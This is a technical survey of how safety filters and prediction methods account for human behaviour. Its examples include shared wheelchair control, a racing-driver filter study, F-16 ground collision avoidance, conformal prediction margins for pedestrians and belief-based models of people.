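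A wheelchair that fails a quarter of the time is not safe, and the certified figure is uncertain. Jansen and colleagues calculate that 265 samples are enough to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 99 percent confidence, the probability that the user meets the specification. But the blend exceeds its requirement by only 0.047. Blending should reduce the effect of errors in the human strategy, since the user has only part of the control, but an estimate accurate to 0.047 would take about 1,200 samples.

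### When one number about the operator is wrong

A small model from the same paper shows how an error about the operator changes the certified probability. It has two decisions in a row, and one can think of them as two chances to get past the vacuum cleaner. At each decision the wheelchair can hurry or take care. Hurrying goes wrong with probability 0.6 and taking care with probability 0.4, and the wheelchair crashes only if both decisions go wrong. If it hurries with probability q each time, the probability of a crash is

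(0.4 + 0.2q)²

This is 0.36 if the wheelchair always hurries, 0.25 if it hurries half the time and 0.16 if it never does. The specification allows at most 0.21, so q, the probability that the wheelchair hurries, may be at most 0.29.

Suppose the designer estimates that the user hurries half the time, and gives the user and the machine equal weight. The machine's strategy must then hurry only about 8 percent of the time, because the average of 0.5 and 0.08 is 0.29. If the user in fact hurries 80 percent of the time, the blended value is 0.44 and the probability of a crash is 0.238. The same calculation for other weights gives:

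| How often the user really hurries | User's weight 0.5 | User's weight 0.1 | User's weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as estimated) | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 80% | 0.238 | 0.216 | 0.210 |
| 100% | 0.258 | 0.219 | 0.210 |

The error matters more when the user has more control. A designer who trusts the estimate can give the user a weight of up to 0.58, but crashes may exceed the limit if the estimate is wrong. A designer who assumes nothing about the user must allow for someone who always hurries, which lowers the maximum weight to 0.29.

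### Filters that need no model of the operator

A safety filter does not need such an estimate, because its proof covers every command the operator might give. The human-centred safety filter in *Safety with Agency* applies this approach to racing drivers, who aim to drive as close to the limit as possible.

The filter uses two functions. V(x) is the safety value of the current state, as in a worst-case game. Q(x, u) is the safety value if the driver's car takes action u now and the safest possible actions afterwards. At each control step, the filter picks the action u closest to the driver's own command that satisfies

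Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The researchers used 0.7, so the safety value could fall by at most 30 percent in one step, which lasted a thirtieth of a second. With γ = 0, the filter changes nothing until the driver's action would take the car out of the safe set. A larger γ makes it intervene earlier and more gently. The condition always has a solution inside the safe set, because the safest action keeps Q equal to V.

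This is a barrier condition, but the usual version requires the machine's equations of motion to predict the next state. Here a neural network learns Q by trial and error instead, so the method works even with a commercial racing simulator whose equations are hidden. Training took more than three weeks.

The proof holds only if the learned Q is correct, and the researchers found that Q was not accurate enough to use alone. When the filter searched all actions for the one closest to the driver's, it did not keep the car safe enough. They therefore restricted the search to 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the fallback policy's action. Of the mixtures that met the condition, the filter chose the one closest to the driver's command.

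The filter also assumes that people in other cars drive like the simulator's ordinary opponents. The researchers trained it against those opponents because, in a worst-case game, an opponent could drive into the side of the car at any time, which would rule out overtaking. They state that the filter cannot guarantee that there will be no collisions.

### What the racing drivers experienced

In the study, 83 participants drove a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit against one opponent. The new filter assisted 29 of them, and another 29 had a least-restrictive filter, which takes over completely at the last moment. Both filters used the same neural network. The other 25 had no assistance, although the researchers told everyone that they might receive some. Each person drove for 5 minutes without help, 10 minutes in the assigned condition and another 5 minutes without help.

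Drivers with the new filter left the track significantly less often than those without assistance, and had significantly fewer failures overall. They also had fewer collisions, but not significantly fewer. The researchers suggest that collisions may have been undercounted for unassisted drivers, because those who overtook too fast often ran off the track before they could hit anyone. The new filter had slightly fewer failures than the last-moment filter, but this difference was not statistically significant.

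The new filter acted during 30 percent of the driving time, compared with 20 percent for the last-moment filter, but its corrections were smaller. It changed the driver's input by an average of 0.184, compared with 0.305, where each control runs from −1 to 1. Participants using the new filter reported significantly more control and a smoother drive than those with the last-moment filter. They were also more satisfied than either of the other groups.

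*Safety with Agency* concludes that the new filter does not reduce people's sense of control compared with driving unassisted, but the evidence for this is weaker. The unassisted group gave the highest average rating for control. The difference from the new filter was not significant, but with groups of 25 and 29 people, the study could easily have missed a modest loss. Drivers in both filter groups also became slower in the final session, after the filters were removed, while the unassisted group kept improving. This difference was not significant either, but it is consistent with drivers having come to rely on the filter.

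### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft have carried a safety filter of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), for more than a decade. It takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds, while the cockpit sounded warnings and an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

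Auto GCAS is a rollout filter on the F-16 with one fallback manoeuvre, which rolls the aircraft to wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path of that manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety margin of the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. Pilots already knew the manoeuvre from training, which helped them trust the system.

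Unusually, preventing collisions is its third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering. To decide when an intervention would count as interference, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, then measured how much time was left before a recovery would only just clear the ground. They concluded that an alert pilot would already have acted by the time 1.5 seconds remained, so the system should wait until then. An aircraft falling at 900 feet per second, the average for the student's aircraft, loses about 1,350 feet in that time.

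The racing drivers liked last-moment intervention less than the fighter pilots did, probably because they were always close to the limit and the filter overrode them for a fifth of the session. A fighter pilot may never experience a recovery, and one who does is probably unconscious or has lost track of the ground. Pilots had more reason to fear unnecessary recoveries, and one told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off.

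The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the manufacturer counted at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved when it announced the contract. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the F-35 received the technology in 2019 and that the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft. These rescues are good evidence that overriding a person can save lives, but they don't show how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

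### Should the machine overrule the person?

Li and colleagues gave the driver the final say in their handover system because they considered it unsafe for a machine with an imperfect model of the surroundings to overrule a person. This objection applies to safety filters too, because a wrong model can make the filter cause harm as well as invalidate its proof. Suppose a driver brakes hard behind a stopped car and would stop just in time. A filter that underestimates the brakes and has not detected a lorry in the next lane could steer the driver's car into the lorry.

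Feng and colleagues describe the crash of a Global Hawk drone whose operator commanded it to taxi at 6 knots. But its mission-planning software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway.

Leaving the final decision to a person is also dangerous. The student pilot over Arizona could not respond to the warnings or the instructor. A system that only had to sound an alarm would have met its specification, but the aircraft would still have hit the ground.

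Whether the controller or the operator should prevail depends on how often each is wrong when they disagree and how much harm each error would do. The case for overriding the pilot is strong for Auto GCAS, because terrain does not move, the system has a map of it, and a pilot still diving with 1.5 seconds left is very unlikely to have a good reason. The case is weaker for a car in a busy street, where a driver who suddenly swerves may have seen a child that the sensors missed.

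A filter that waits until the last moment to intervene also corrects the person less often when the person is right. If its model were wrong, the gentler racing filter would make unnecessary corrections more often than the last-moment filter, although most of them would be smaller.

Auto GCAS addresses part of the objection differently. It does not start a recovery if it detects a fault in a subsystem it depends on, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. These overrides protect a pilot who knows that the system is wrong, but they bring back an assumption about the person, because the aircraft is then safe only if the pilot does not interrupt a needed recovery. An unconscious pilot will not interrupt one, but a disoriented pilot who fights the recovery may.

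## Statistical guarantees from recorded human behaviour

The drone footage from Aachen gave the largest observed value for each property of the road users, but no measure of how often later road users would exceed it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, provides such a measure. It uses a predictor's errors on recorded people to set a margin that will contain its error on the next person with a chosen probability. The designer doesn't need to bound what people can do or explain why they do it. The assumption about people is that the recorded cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent cases drawn from one population satisfy this assumption.

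### From recorded errors to a safety margin

Suppose a car has a program that predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next few seconds, and the designer has N recorded walks that played no part in training it. For each walk, the designer computes a score, which is the largest distance between the predicted position ŷ and the actual position y at any time t:

s = max over t of ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖

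The designer then sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the margin r, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the permitted failure probability, and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95, so r is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this works. When the next pedestrian's score is added to the 99 recorded ones, exchangeability makes it equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The new score is no larger than r if it takes one of the first 95 places, so the probability of this is 95/100, or slightly more if scores can tie. The proof still holds if the predictor is bad, but r is larger. With fewer than 19 recordings, the required rank k is greater than the number of recordings N, and the method gives no finite margin.

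The margin defines a tube of all paths that stay within r of the predicted path at every step. The planner looks for the best route that keeps the required separation from all of them. If the car must stay 0.8 m from people and r is 0.6 m, it has to stay 1.4 m from the predicted position at each step. If such a route exists, a pedestrian who remains in the tube is never closer than 0.8 m, so the chance of a violation is at most 5 percent.

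### What the 95 percent covers

The probability is taken over both collecting 99 recordings and then meeting one new person. A designer who records once and uses the margin for years relies on a single set of recordings, which may be unrepresentative. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for this uncertainty. For 99 independent recordings, it implies that about one set in twenty produces a tube that contains fewer than 91 percent of later pedestrians.

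A designer can also require a stronger guarantee, with 95 percent confidence that the recordings used give coverage of at least 95 percent. The ranking rule in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) then sets r to the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. This guarantee requires independent recordings from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

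Even then, the 95 percent is an average over people and situations. If nine pedestrians in ten are adults, the theorem allows a tube that contains 99 percent of the adults but only 59 percent of the children, because its overall coverage is still 95 percent. The same problem arises with situations in the braking data from Aachen. If the 328 recorded cases were exchangeable with the next one, the chance that the next vehicle brakes harder than the recorded maximum would be at most 1 in 329, but those rare exceptions would include the emergencies.

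The average is also taken per encounter, so if a delivery robot passes 200 people a day with α = 0.05, about ten of them will leave their tubes on an average day. Most of these departures will be harmless, because leaving the tube leads to a collision only if the person moves towards the robot's path.

### People react to the plan

A more basic problem is that people respond to the machine. Suppose the designer records pedestrians in front of a slow, hesitant car and obtains a small margin. The planner uses this margin to drive faster and closer to pedestrians, and some who used to cross now wait or hurry. The new cases are no longer exchangeable with the recordings, so the proof does not apply. Recording again with the faster car changes the margin, and therefore the driving and the pedestrians' behaviour. A worst-case game avoids this problem because its bound on people's actions already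 includes their responses to the car.

Binny and Dixit measured the effect with simulated vehicles that avoid one another, calibrating the margins once and then driving with them. With three vehicles, the true position fell outside the predicted region in 40 percent of predictions, against a target of 10 percent. With two vehicles, it did so in 0.3 percent, against a target of 15 percent; the margin was far too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. So a designer cannot tell in advance whether reactions will make a margin calibrated earlier too small or too large.

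### Enlarging the margin before changing the plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, repair the proof by limiting how much people's behaviour can change from one plan to the next. In each episode j of their method, the car has a margin r_j and a plan π_j, a fixed sequence of control inputs. The car carries out the plan many times in the same situation, and the designer computes a new error quantile q_j from the pedestrians' recorded paths. This quantile is valid for the plan just used, but not yet for the next one.

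The step to the next plan rests on a Lipschitz bound, an assumption that a small change in one quantity causes at most a proportionally small change in another. Here, a pedestrian with the same intentions changes path by at most

β × (largest change in the car's input at any step)

A prediction error can grow by no more than the path moves, so the next margin is safe if

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β · ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖

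This is circular, because the planner needs r_{j+1} to compute π_{j+1}. A computer can search for the smallest margin that satisfies the condition. Alternatively, the designer assumes that the plan itself changes by at most L for each metre of margin. With κ = βL, the condition becomes r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|, and for κ below 1 its smallest solution is

- (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j is at most r_j;
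- (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j is larger.

If the car starts with a margin of 2 m, the measured quantile is 0.8 m and κ is 0.25, the next margin is 1.04 m. The 0.24 m added to the quantile allows for pedestrians who react to the bolder plan. If the quantile had been 2.3 m, the margin would have grown to 2.4 m.

The first margin has to come from another source, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the designer knows a safe one. They suggest choosing it large enough for any plan the car could follow. The method therefore starts with something close to a fixed bound on human behaviour, which is the kind of assumption that recordings were supposed to replace.

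The margins are guaranteed to settle only under two further conditions. There must be a margin r* such that driving with it leads to errors whose quantile is also r*. The quantile must also change by at most κ metres for each metre of change in the margin, with κ below 1/3. Each episode then multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is two thirds for κ = 0.25, and adds some sampling error. Each episode's safety guarantee applies whether or not the margins settle, but it has its own chance of being invalid because the recordings were unrepresentative. At 5 percent per episode, these chances add up to 100 percent over 20 episodes, so the theorem gives no assurance that all 20 margins were valid.

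Both case studies were simulations with a target coverage of 90 percent. In the first, a car passed a pedestrian who drifted at 0.5 m/s and moved smoothly away from the car. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. They ran each plan 1,000 times, and the margin settled at about 0.78 m with coverage on target. When they recalibrated without the allowance for reactions, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the margin had stabilised. Calibrating only once gave a margin of about 0.54 m and coverage near zero. However, this pedestrian always retreats from the car, so leaving the tube was less dangerous than it would be with people who sometimes step forward.

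The second study put one drone among five others. The drone's margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, and it made better progress towards its goal. Every method tested kept the drones safe in all runs, so the study can't show that the repair prevented collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training. The study also used κ = 0.6, which is outside the range in which the theorem guarantees convergence. It used the largest of five separate margins, which guarantees 90 percent coverage for each drone but only 50 percent for all five together, although measured coverage stayed above 90 percent.

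Later papers extend the idea. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the enlarged margin to controllers based on barrier functions, and Cherenson and Panagou use it for teams of robots. A bound on reactions is easier to justify for robots than for people, because the designer wrote the programs that determine how the robots react.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

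For people, the Lipschitz bound is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car is at least 4 s away, and otherwise waits. If the car is 20 m away, the pedestrian crosses when it is travelling at 5 m/s but waits when it is travelling at 5.1 m/s. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian's positions in the two cases are 4.2 m apart after three seconds. A 0.1 m/s change in the car's speed caused that difference, so the Lipschitz constant β must be at least 42. Comparing 5 m/s with 5.01 m/s raises the minimum to 420. The two speeds can be arbitrarily close, so no finite β is large enough.

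People have different thresholds, so a slightly faster car changes only a few decisions. But the proof bounds the change in each person's path, so it fails even if only a few people change their decisions. The margin can also change sharply. Suppose the predictor expects everyone to wait, people who wait stay within 0.3 m of the prediction, and the margin must cover 95 percent of people (α = 0.05). If 4 percent of people cross, a margin of 0.3 m is enough. If 6 percent cross, the margin must cover some of them too, so it has to be 14 times as large, at 4.2 m.

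Even where the bound holds, it can be too loose to be useful. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a general formula for β that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the smoothly retreating pedestrian in their study, the formula gives a β of about 190 if the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart. A change of 0.1 m/s in the car's velocity would then require an allowance of 19 m, although the pedestrian covers at most about 7.5 m in the 5 s of the plan. The researchers suggest estimating the constants from data instead, by computing plans for a range of margins and taking the steepest change observed. The guarantee then also depends on the estimate being high enough, and if the tested plans do not span the pedestrian's threshold, the data will not show the jump.

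A designer could keep the margin above 4.2 m, so that the tube contains both choices. The car would then treat everybody at the kerb as if they might step out, just as it would under a fixed bound on walking speed. Predicting both choices and inferring which one the person is making would be less wasteful, and designers have used conformal prediction to certify filters that track beliefs about that choice.

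### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit set the margin by repeated measurement instead of adding an allowance for reactions. Their controller first drives with no margin and records how the others behave. It then computes a margin from those records, drives with it and records again. The process repeats until the margin barely changes, with a smoothing rule limiting the change in each round. A second variant also retrains the predictor in every round.

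The guarantee applies only once driving with the margin produces the same behaviour that was used to calculate the margin. Earlier rounds have no safety proof, so nobody could responsibly run them among real pedestrians. In the two-vehicle tests, the controller without a margin crashed in 43 percent of runs.

The proof of convergence assumes that margins and behaviour influence each other only weakly and smoothly. Binny and Dixit justify part of this assumption for constraints that vary "without abrupt switching", a condition that the pedestrian at the kerb does not meet. They also argue that the margin should move no further than the distribution of paths does, but in the kerb example the average path moves by about 8 cm while the margin grows by 3.9 m.

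They tested each method in 200 simulated runs. A run counted as a success if the controlled vehicle reached its goal within 30 s and nobody collided:

| Method | Two vehicles: success | Two vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: success | Three vehicles: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | 43.0% | 24.5% | 35.2% |
| Calibrated once | 90.5% | 0.0% | 88.5% | 2.3% |
| Recalibrated | 96.5% | 0.5% | 87.5% | 1.0% |
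| Recalibrated and retrained | 97.0% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods. This is a relative figure, which matches the rise in success rate from 88.5 to 97.0 percent with three vehicles, or 8.5 percentage points. With two vehicles, the success rate rose because there were fewer deadlocks, while collisions rose slightly. With three, recalibration alone did not improve the success rate. Its margins paused at an unstable point and began to change again when the researchers ran it for longer, so meeting the stopping rule does not show that behaviour has settled.

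### Simulating how people will react

Huang and colleagues move the trial and error into a simulator, so nobody is exposed to the early plans. Before each manoeuvre, their robot makes a plan without safety margins and simulates how the people around it would respond. It measures the predictor's errors on those simulated people, computes a margin for each future step and plans again. The robot can do this fast enough to replan while moving through a crowd.

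The safety theorem holds if the cycle converges, so that the final plan produces the same human behaviour as the one before it. It also requires real people to behave like the simulated ones. Even then, the guaranteed probability of avoiding everyone is only

1 − α × (number of people) × (number of predicted steps)

With α = 0.05, ten people and five steps, this bound is −1.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 95 percent guarantee for the same crowd would require α = 0.001 and at least 999 recorded errors for each step.

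In simulated crowds of ten, the predicted regions contained a person's whole path 93 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for margins computed beforehand from crowds without a robot. Both figures exceed the 75 percent that the theory requires for one person over five steps. Despite the higher coverage, the robot was no more successful, reaching its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 99 for the older method.

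These tests also could not reveal a mismatch between simulated and real people, because the same collision-avoidance program, ORCA, controlled the people in both the robot's simulator and the test. One round of simulation worked about as well as ten, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the shared program. They expect real crowds to need more rounds. More rounds would help make the plan consistent with the simulated reactions, but they cannot correct errors in how the simulator models people.

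### Adaptive margins and risk control

Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the margin after a person leaves the predicted region and shrinks it while predictions succeed, without trying to foresee how people will react. It assumes almost nothing about people, but it guarantees only that the fraction of failed predictions approaches the target α over a long time. A robot that is alone in a corridor for most of the day could meet a 5 percent target even if its predictions fail nearly every time someone comes close.

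Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object in *When Environments Shift* that long-run average guarantees do not ensure safety at any particular time. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the adaptive version that keeps the long-run guarantee covered 91 to 96 percent of paths in crowds of ten. With five people, it had less data to learn from, and coverage fell below 75 percent in a notable number of runs.

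Rahaman and colleagues instead generate artificial recordings to match conditions that the car can observe, such as traffic density, and enlarge the margin to allow for errors in the generator. This kept coverage at the 90 percent target across ten simulated environments. Their method handles changes that the car does not cause, but leaves people's reactions to the car for future work. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses changes that a new controller causes. Before the controller is used, the method reweights old data to resemble the data the controller will produce. This requires knowing how the controller will change the data, and the method must start from a controller already known to be safe.

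Conformal risk control limits the average size of an error instead of how often one occurs. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues apply it to a barrier-function filter in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026). They compare the barrier condition computed from the predicted human action with the one computed from the actual action, and choose a margin that keeps the average excess error below α plus an unknown term that measures how far the data depart from exchangeability. They expect this term to be small if behaviour changes gradually. A neural network then picks the margin for each moment.

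The theorem bounds the probability of a violation at each time step separately. This is stronger than a bound on the long-run average but weaker than the same bound on a whole run. A run in the head-on test lasts 80 steps, so if each step is safe with probability 0.99, the chance of a violation somewhere in the run could be as high as 80 percent.

In simulated crowds, the robot collided in 3.0 percent of runs with the adjustable margin, 10.2 percent with a fixed margin, and 38.8 percent with a barrier filter that ignored uncertainty about people. It reached its goal in 84.8 percent of runs with the adjustable margin, compared with 31.6 percent with the fixed one. The adjustable system's recorded rate of safety violations was still 53.2 percent, though most involved no contact. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it missed its 99 percent target because the network's margins are imperfect,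 and they expect it to do worse if people behave differently from the training data. Those data came from real pedestrians, recorded with no robot present.

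## Updating the model of the person during the interaction

A conformal margin comes from recordings of other people, but a controller can also adjust its assumption about a person as it observes them. If someone has been walking steadily towards a doorway, the controller may exclude a sudden turn from its action bound and let the robot pass closer. The proof then holds only if the person's next move is within the narrowed bound. A designer therefore has to decide how quickly the bound narrows and how it widens again after an unexpected move.

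### People who mostly choose well

Most methods of this kind start from the Boltzmann model, also known as the noisily rational model. It assumes that people usually pick good actions, and that they pick an action less often the worse it is. If Q(u) scores how well action u serves the person's goal, the probability of u is

P(u) = exp(β·Q(u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(u′))

where the sum runs over every action u′ open to the person. The coefficient β is unrelated to the Lipschitz constant of the same name in the conformal proofs. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The designer has to supply the goal or a list of possible goals, and whether anyone can infer goals reliably is a separate question.

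The Boltzmann model comes from a theory about choices between distinct options, and it can go wrong for movements, many of which are nearly alike. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked people to choose a route round an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. A second group saw two extra routes on the right, both similar to the one already there. The model predicts that only 23 percent of this group would go left, because three of the four good routes were now on the right, but 41 percent did.

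*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) says that the Boltzmann model, though widely used, fails to capture people who are systematically suboptimal. Someone who takes the same long way home every day is easy to predict, but with a low β the model treats that person's choices as random.

### Reading a low β as a wrong model

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person, whereas psychologists and roboticists traditionally interpreted it as a measure of how rational the person is. A person who walks round a coffee spill is rational, but looks irrational to a robot whose map doesn't show the spill. The robot estimates β from what it observes, and when the estimate falls, the robot's predictions spread out.

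Suppose a person can walk straight on or swerve at each step, and swerving makes the route to the assumed goal 1 m longer. The probability of a swerve is then 1/(1 + e^β), or 50 percent for β = 0 and 4.7 percent for β = 3. Suppose the robot considers only these two values and starts with a weight of 90 percent on β = 3. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed action under that β, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the person swerves at the first step, the products are 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043 for β = 3 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for β = 0, so the weight on β = 3 falls to 0.043/0.093, or 46 percent.

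| What the robot has seen | Weight on β = 3 | Predicted chance that the next step is a swerve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 90% | 9% |
| one swerve | 46% | 29% |
| two swerves | 7% | 47% |
| two swerves, then one straight step | 13% | 44% |

Confidence falls faster than it recovers. In this example, it takes eight straight steps to make up for two swerves. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β and let the weights drift slowly back towards equality, so that old observations count for less.

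The example also shows the weakness of the approach. If the controller prepares only for actions with a predicted probability of at least 10 percent, its action bound leaves out the swerve at the start and includes it only after the first one. That first swerve could cause a collision if the robot is already close.

### The test with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation where a quadcopter had to cross the same room. They compared the adaptive β with two fixed values, 0.05 (almost no confidence) and 10 (high confidence). When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three versions kept similar distances. When people walked round a spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person.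 When people headed for a goal that wasn't in the robot's model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version reached its own goal several seconds sooner.

Surprisingly, the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people at the spill, possibly because the planner rejected a position only if the chance of a collision there exceeded 1 percent. A prediction spread thinly over the whole room may give no single spot that much probability. In a worst-case game, by contrast, more uncertainty about the person can only make the robot more careful.

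The safety claim has two further weaknesses. The method assumes that the person does not react to the robot. It also uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole flight, although the risks at separate moments can add up. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

### Putting model confidence into the action bound

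Later work turned these probabilities back into sets of actions. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) estimate β together with a driver's role as leader (who acts first and expects the other car to adapt) or follower. They discard manoeuvres that are very unlikely under the model, use the largest and smallest control inputs among the rest as the action bounds, and solve the worst-case game within those bounds.

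In a simulated roundabout, this filter overrode the car's planner about a fifth as often as a worst-case filter that guarded against everything, provided the other driver behaved as modelled. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, it overrode the planner almost as often as the worst-case filter, because β had fallen and the bound had widened. Neither filter had a collision in 20 interactions with each kind of driver. A version without β, which kept only the estimate of the driver's role, had a collision in 25 percent of its interactions with the distracted driver.

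Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, extended the idea to neural networks that predict what drivers will do. Their predictor, Trajectron++, gives a mean and variance for the driver's steering and acceleration. They divide the variance by β, so a smaller β gives a wider range of actions. Calculating from scratch where the other driver could go under each new range is too slow, so they trained a second network in advance for all the ranges that might arise. Checking for a collision then takes about 4 milliseconds.

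They tested it on two scenes that were rare in the predictor's training data, with the automated car approaching at 21 m/s:

| Scene | Distance from the stop line when the car saw the danger, with β | Without β |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver makes a U-turn from the far lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Another driver runs a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

The car needs 22 m to stop at the hardest braking allowed, 10 m/s², so it stopped safely with β and crashed without it. But Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest permitted β by hand until it worked well in these same two scenes.

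Their action bound is also too narrow to support a proof, so the method is better understood as an early warning than as a guarantee. For each control input, the bound keeps only the central 7.5 percent of the predicted probability. Even at the lowest β, where the range is almost six times as wide, it covers only about 41 percent of the actions originally predicted. The resulting region of positions is larger than these percentages suggest, because it includes the positions a driver would reach by holding the most extreme permitted value for the full 3 s.

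Speed was another obstacle, because updating β and the goal for several people takes a lot of computing. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) represent each person's possible futures by 8,192 sample paths and compute them in parallel on a graphics processor. Their method makes about 125 predictions a second for one person. It is up to 300 times faster than a plain Python version on an ordinary processor, but only about 30 times faster than a compiled one.

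The researchers ran a real robot at up to 1.1 m/s among as many as five people in a 9.6 m by 5.4 m room. At first the predictions filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. The researchers therefore added the assumption to the model that people who are standing still will hardly ever move off fast. This frees up space, but it narrows the prediction for the very people who might suddenly set off. They also report two problems that faster computation doesn't remove: near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour, and people adjusting to the robot.

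### Making the belief part of the state

These methods calculate safety as if the current prediction would last. The robot may then be too cautious, because it ignores what it will learn in the next second, or too bold, because the bound may widen just when there is no longer room to react. The remedy is to include the robot's belief, its current probabilities for what kind of person it faces, in the state. A human action then both moves the person and changes the belief.

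In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019), Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues used such a joint state to predict where people could go. They treated every action above a probability threshold as equally possible, so the prediction depends less on exact probabilities. In one test, the robot knew of two goals, but the person walked to a third, halfway between them. A robot using an ordinary Bayesian predictor collided with the person, but one using their predictor did not.

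The joint state can also be used to work out how long it can take to identify how a person moves. In another example, the robot starts with 90 percent belief that a person moves at random and must reach 90 percent belief that they walk straight. This takes 3.2 s if the person walks perfectly straight, but 11.2 s if they keep veering by 15 degrees, which is only just consistent with walking straight. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) develops this into a general analysis of what a robot could learn and how fast.

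Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, built the belief into the worst-case game itself. The result is a belief-space safety filter. The designer lists possible types of person, written θ, and gives each type its own action bound D_θ. The filter combines the bounds of all the types that are still plausible:

D̂(x, b) = union of D_θ(x) over all types θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

Here x is the physical state, b(θ) is the belief in type θ, and ε is a threshold chosen by the designer. D̂ is the inferred action bound. The safety value then satisfies the Isaacs equation with the belief added to the state:

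V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d in D̂(x, b) of V(next x, next b) }

In the main example, the car meets either a pedestrian (up to 2 m/s) or a Segway rider (up to 8 m/s). With ε = 0.2, the filter guards against both while the belief in each is at least 20 percent. If belief in the Segway rider falls to 15 percent, it guards only against a pedestrian. The car needs 1.5 s to clear the crossing point, so the required distance between the person and the lane falls from 12 m to 3 m.

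The filter never permanently rules out a type of person. If the estimated probability that the person is a Segway rider rises above 20 percent again, the 8 m/s bound applies again. The controller already accounts for this because the game includes changes in belief. It can also act to gain information, for instance by moving so that the person's response reveals their type.

### The Inference Hypothesis

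The safety proof is the same as for an ordinary worst-case game, except that the state is larger and D̂ replaces the fixed bound. The proof therefore holds only if the person's actions stay inside D̂. Hu and colleagues call this condition the Inference Hypothesis. It means that at every step, the person's next action must be possible for at least one type to which the robot already gives a probability of at least ε. If the hypothesis holds and V is exact, a car that starts in the safe set stays safe.

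This assumption about the person is unusual because it concerns the robot's beliefs as well as the person's behaviour. A Segway rider can physically accelerate even while the robot takes them for a pedestrian. Hu and colleagues accept that the restriction comes from the robot's inference and does not cause the person to behave differently. Setting ε to zero removes the restriction and restores the ordinary worst-case game.

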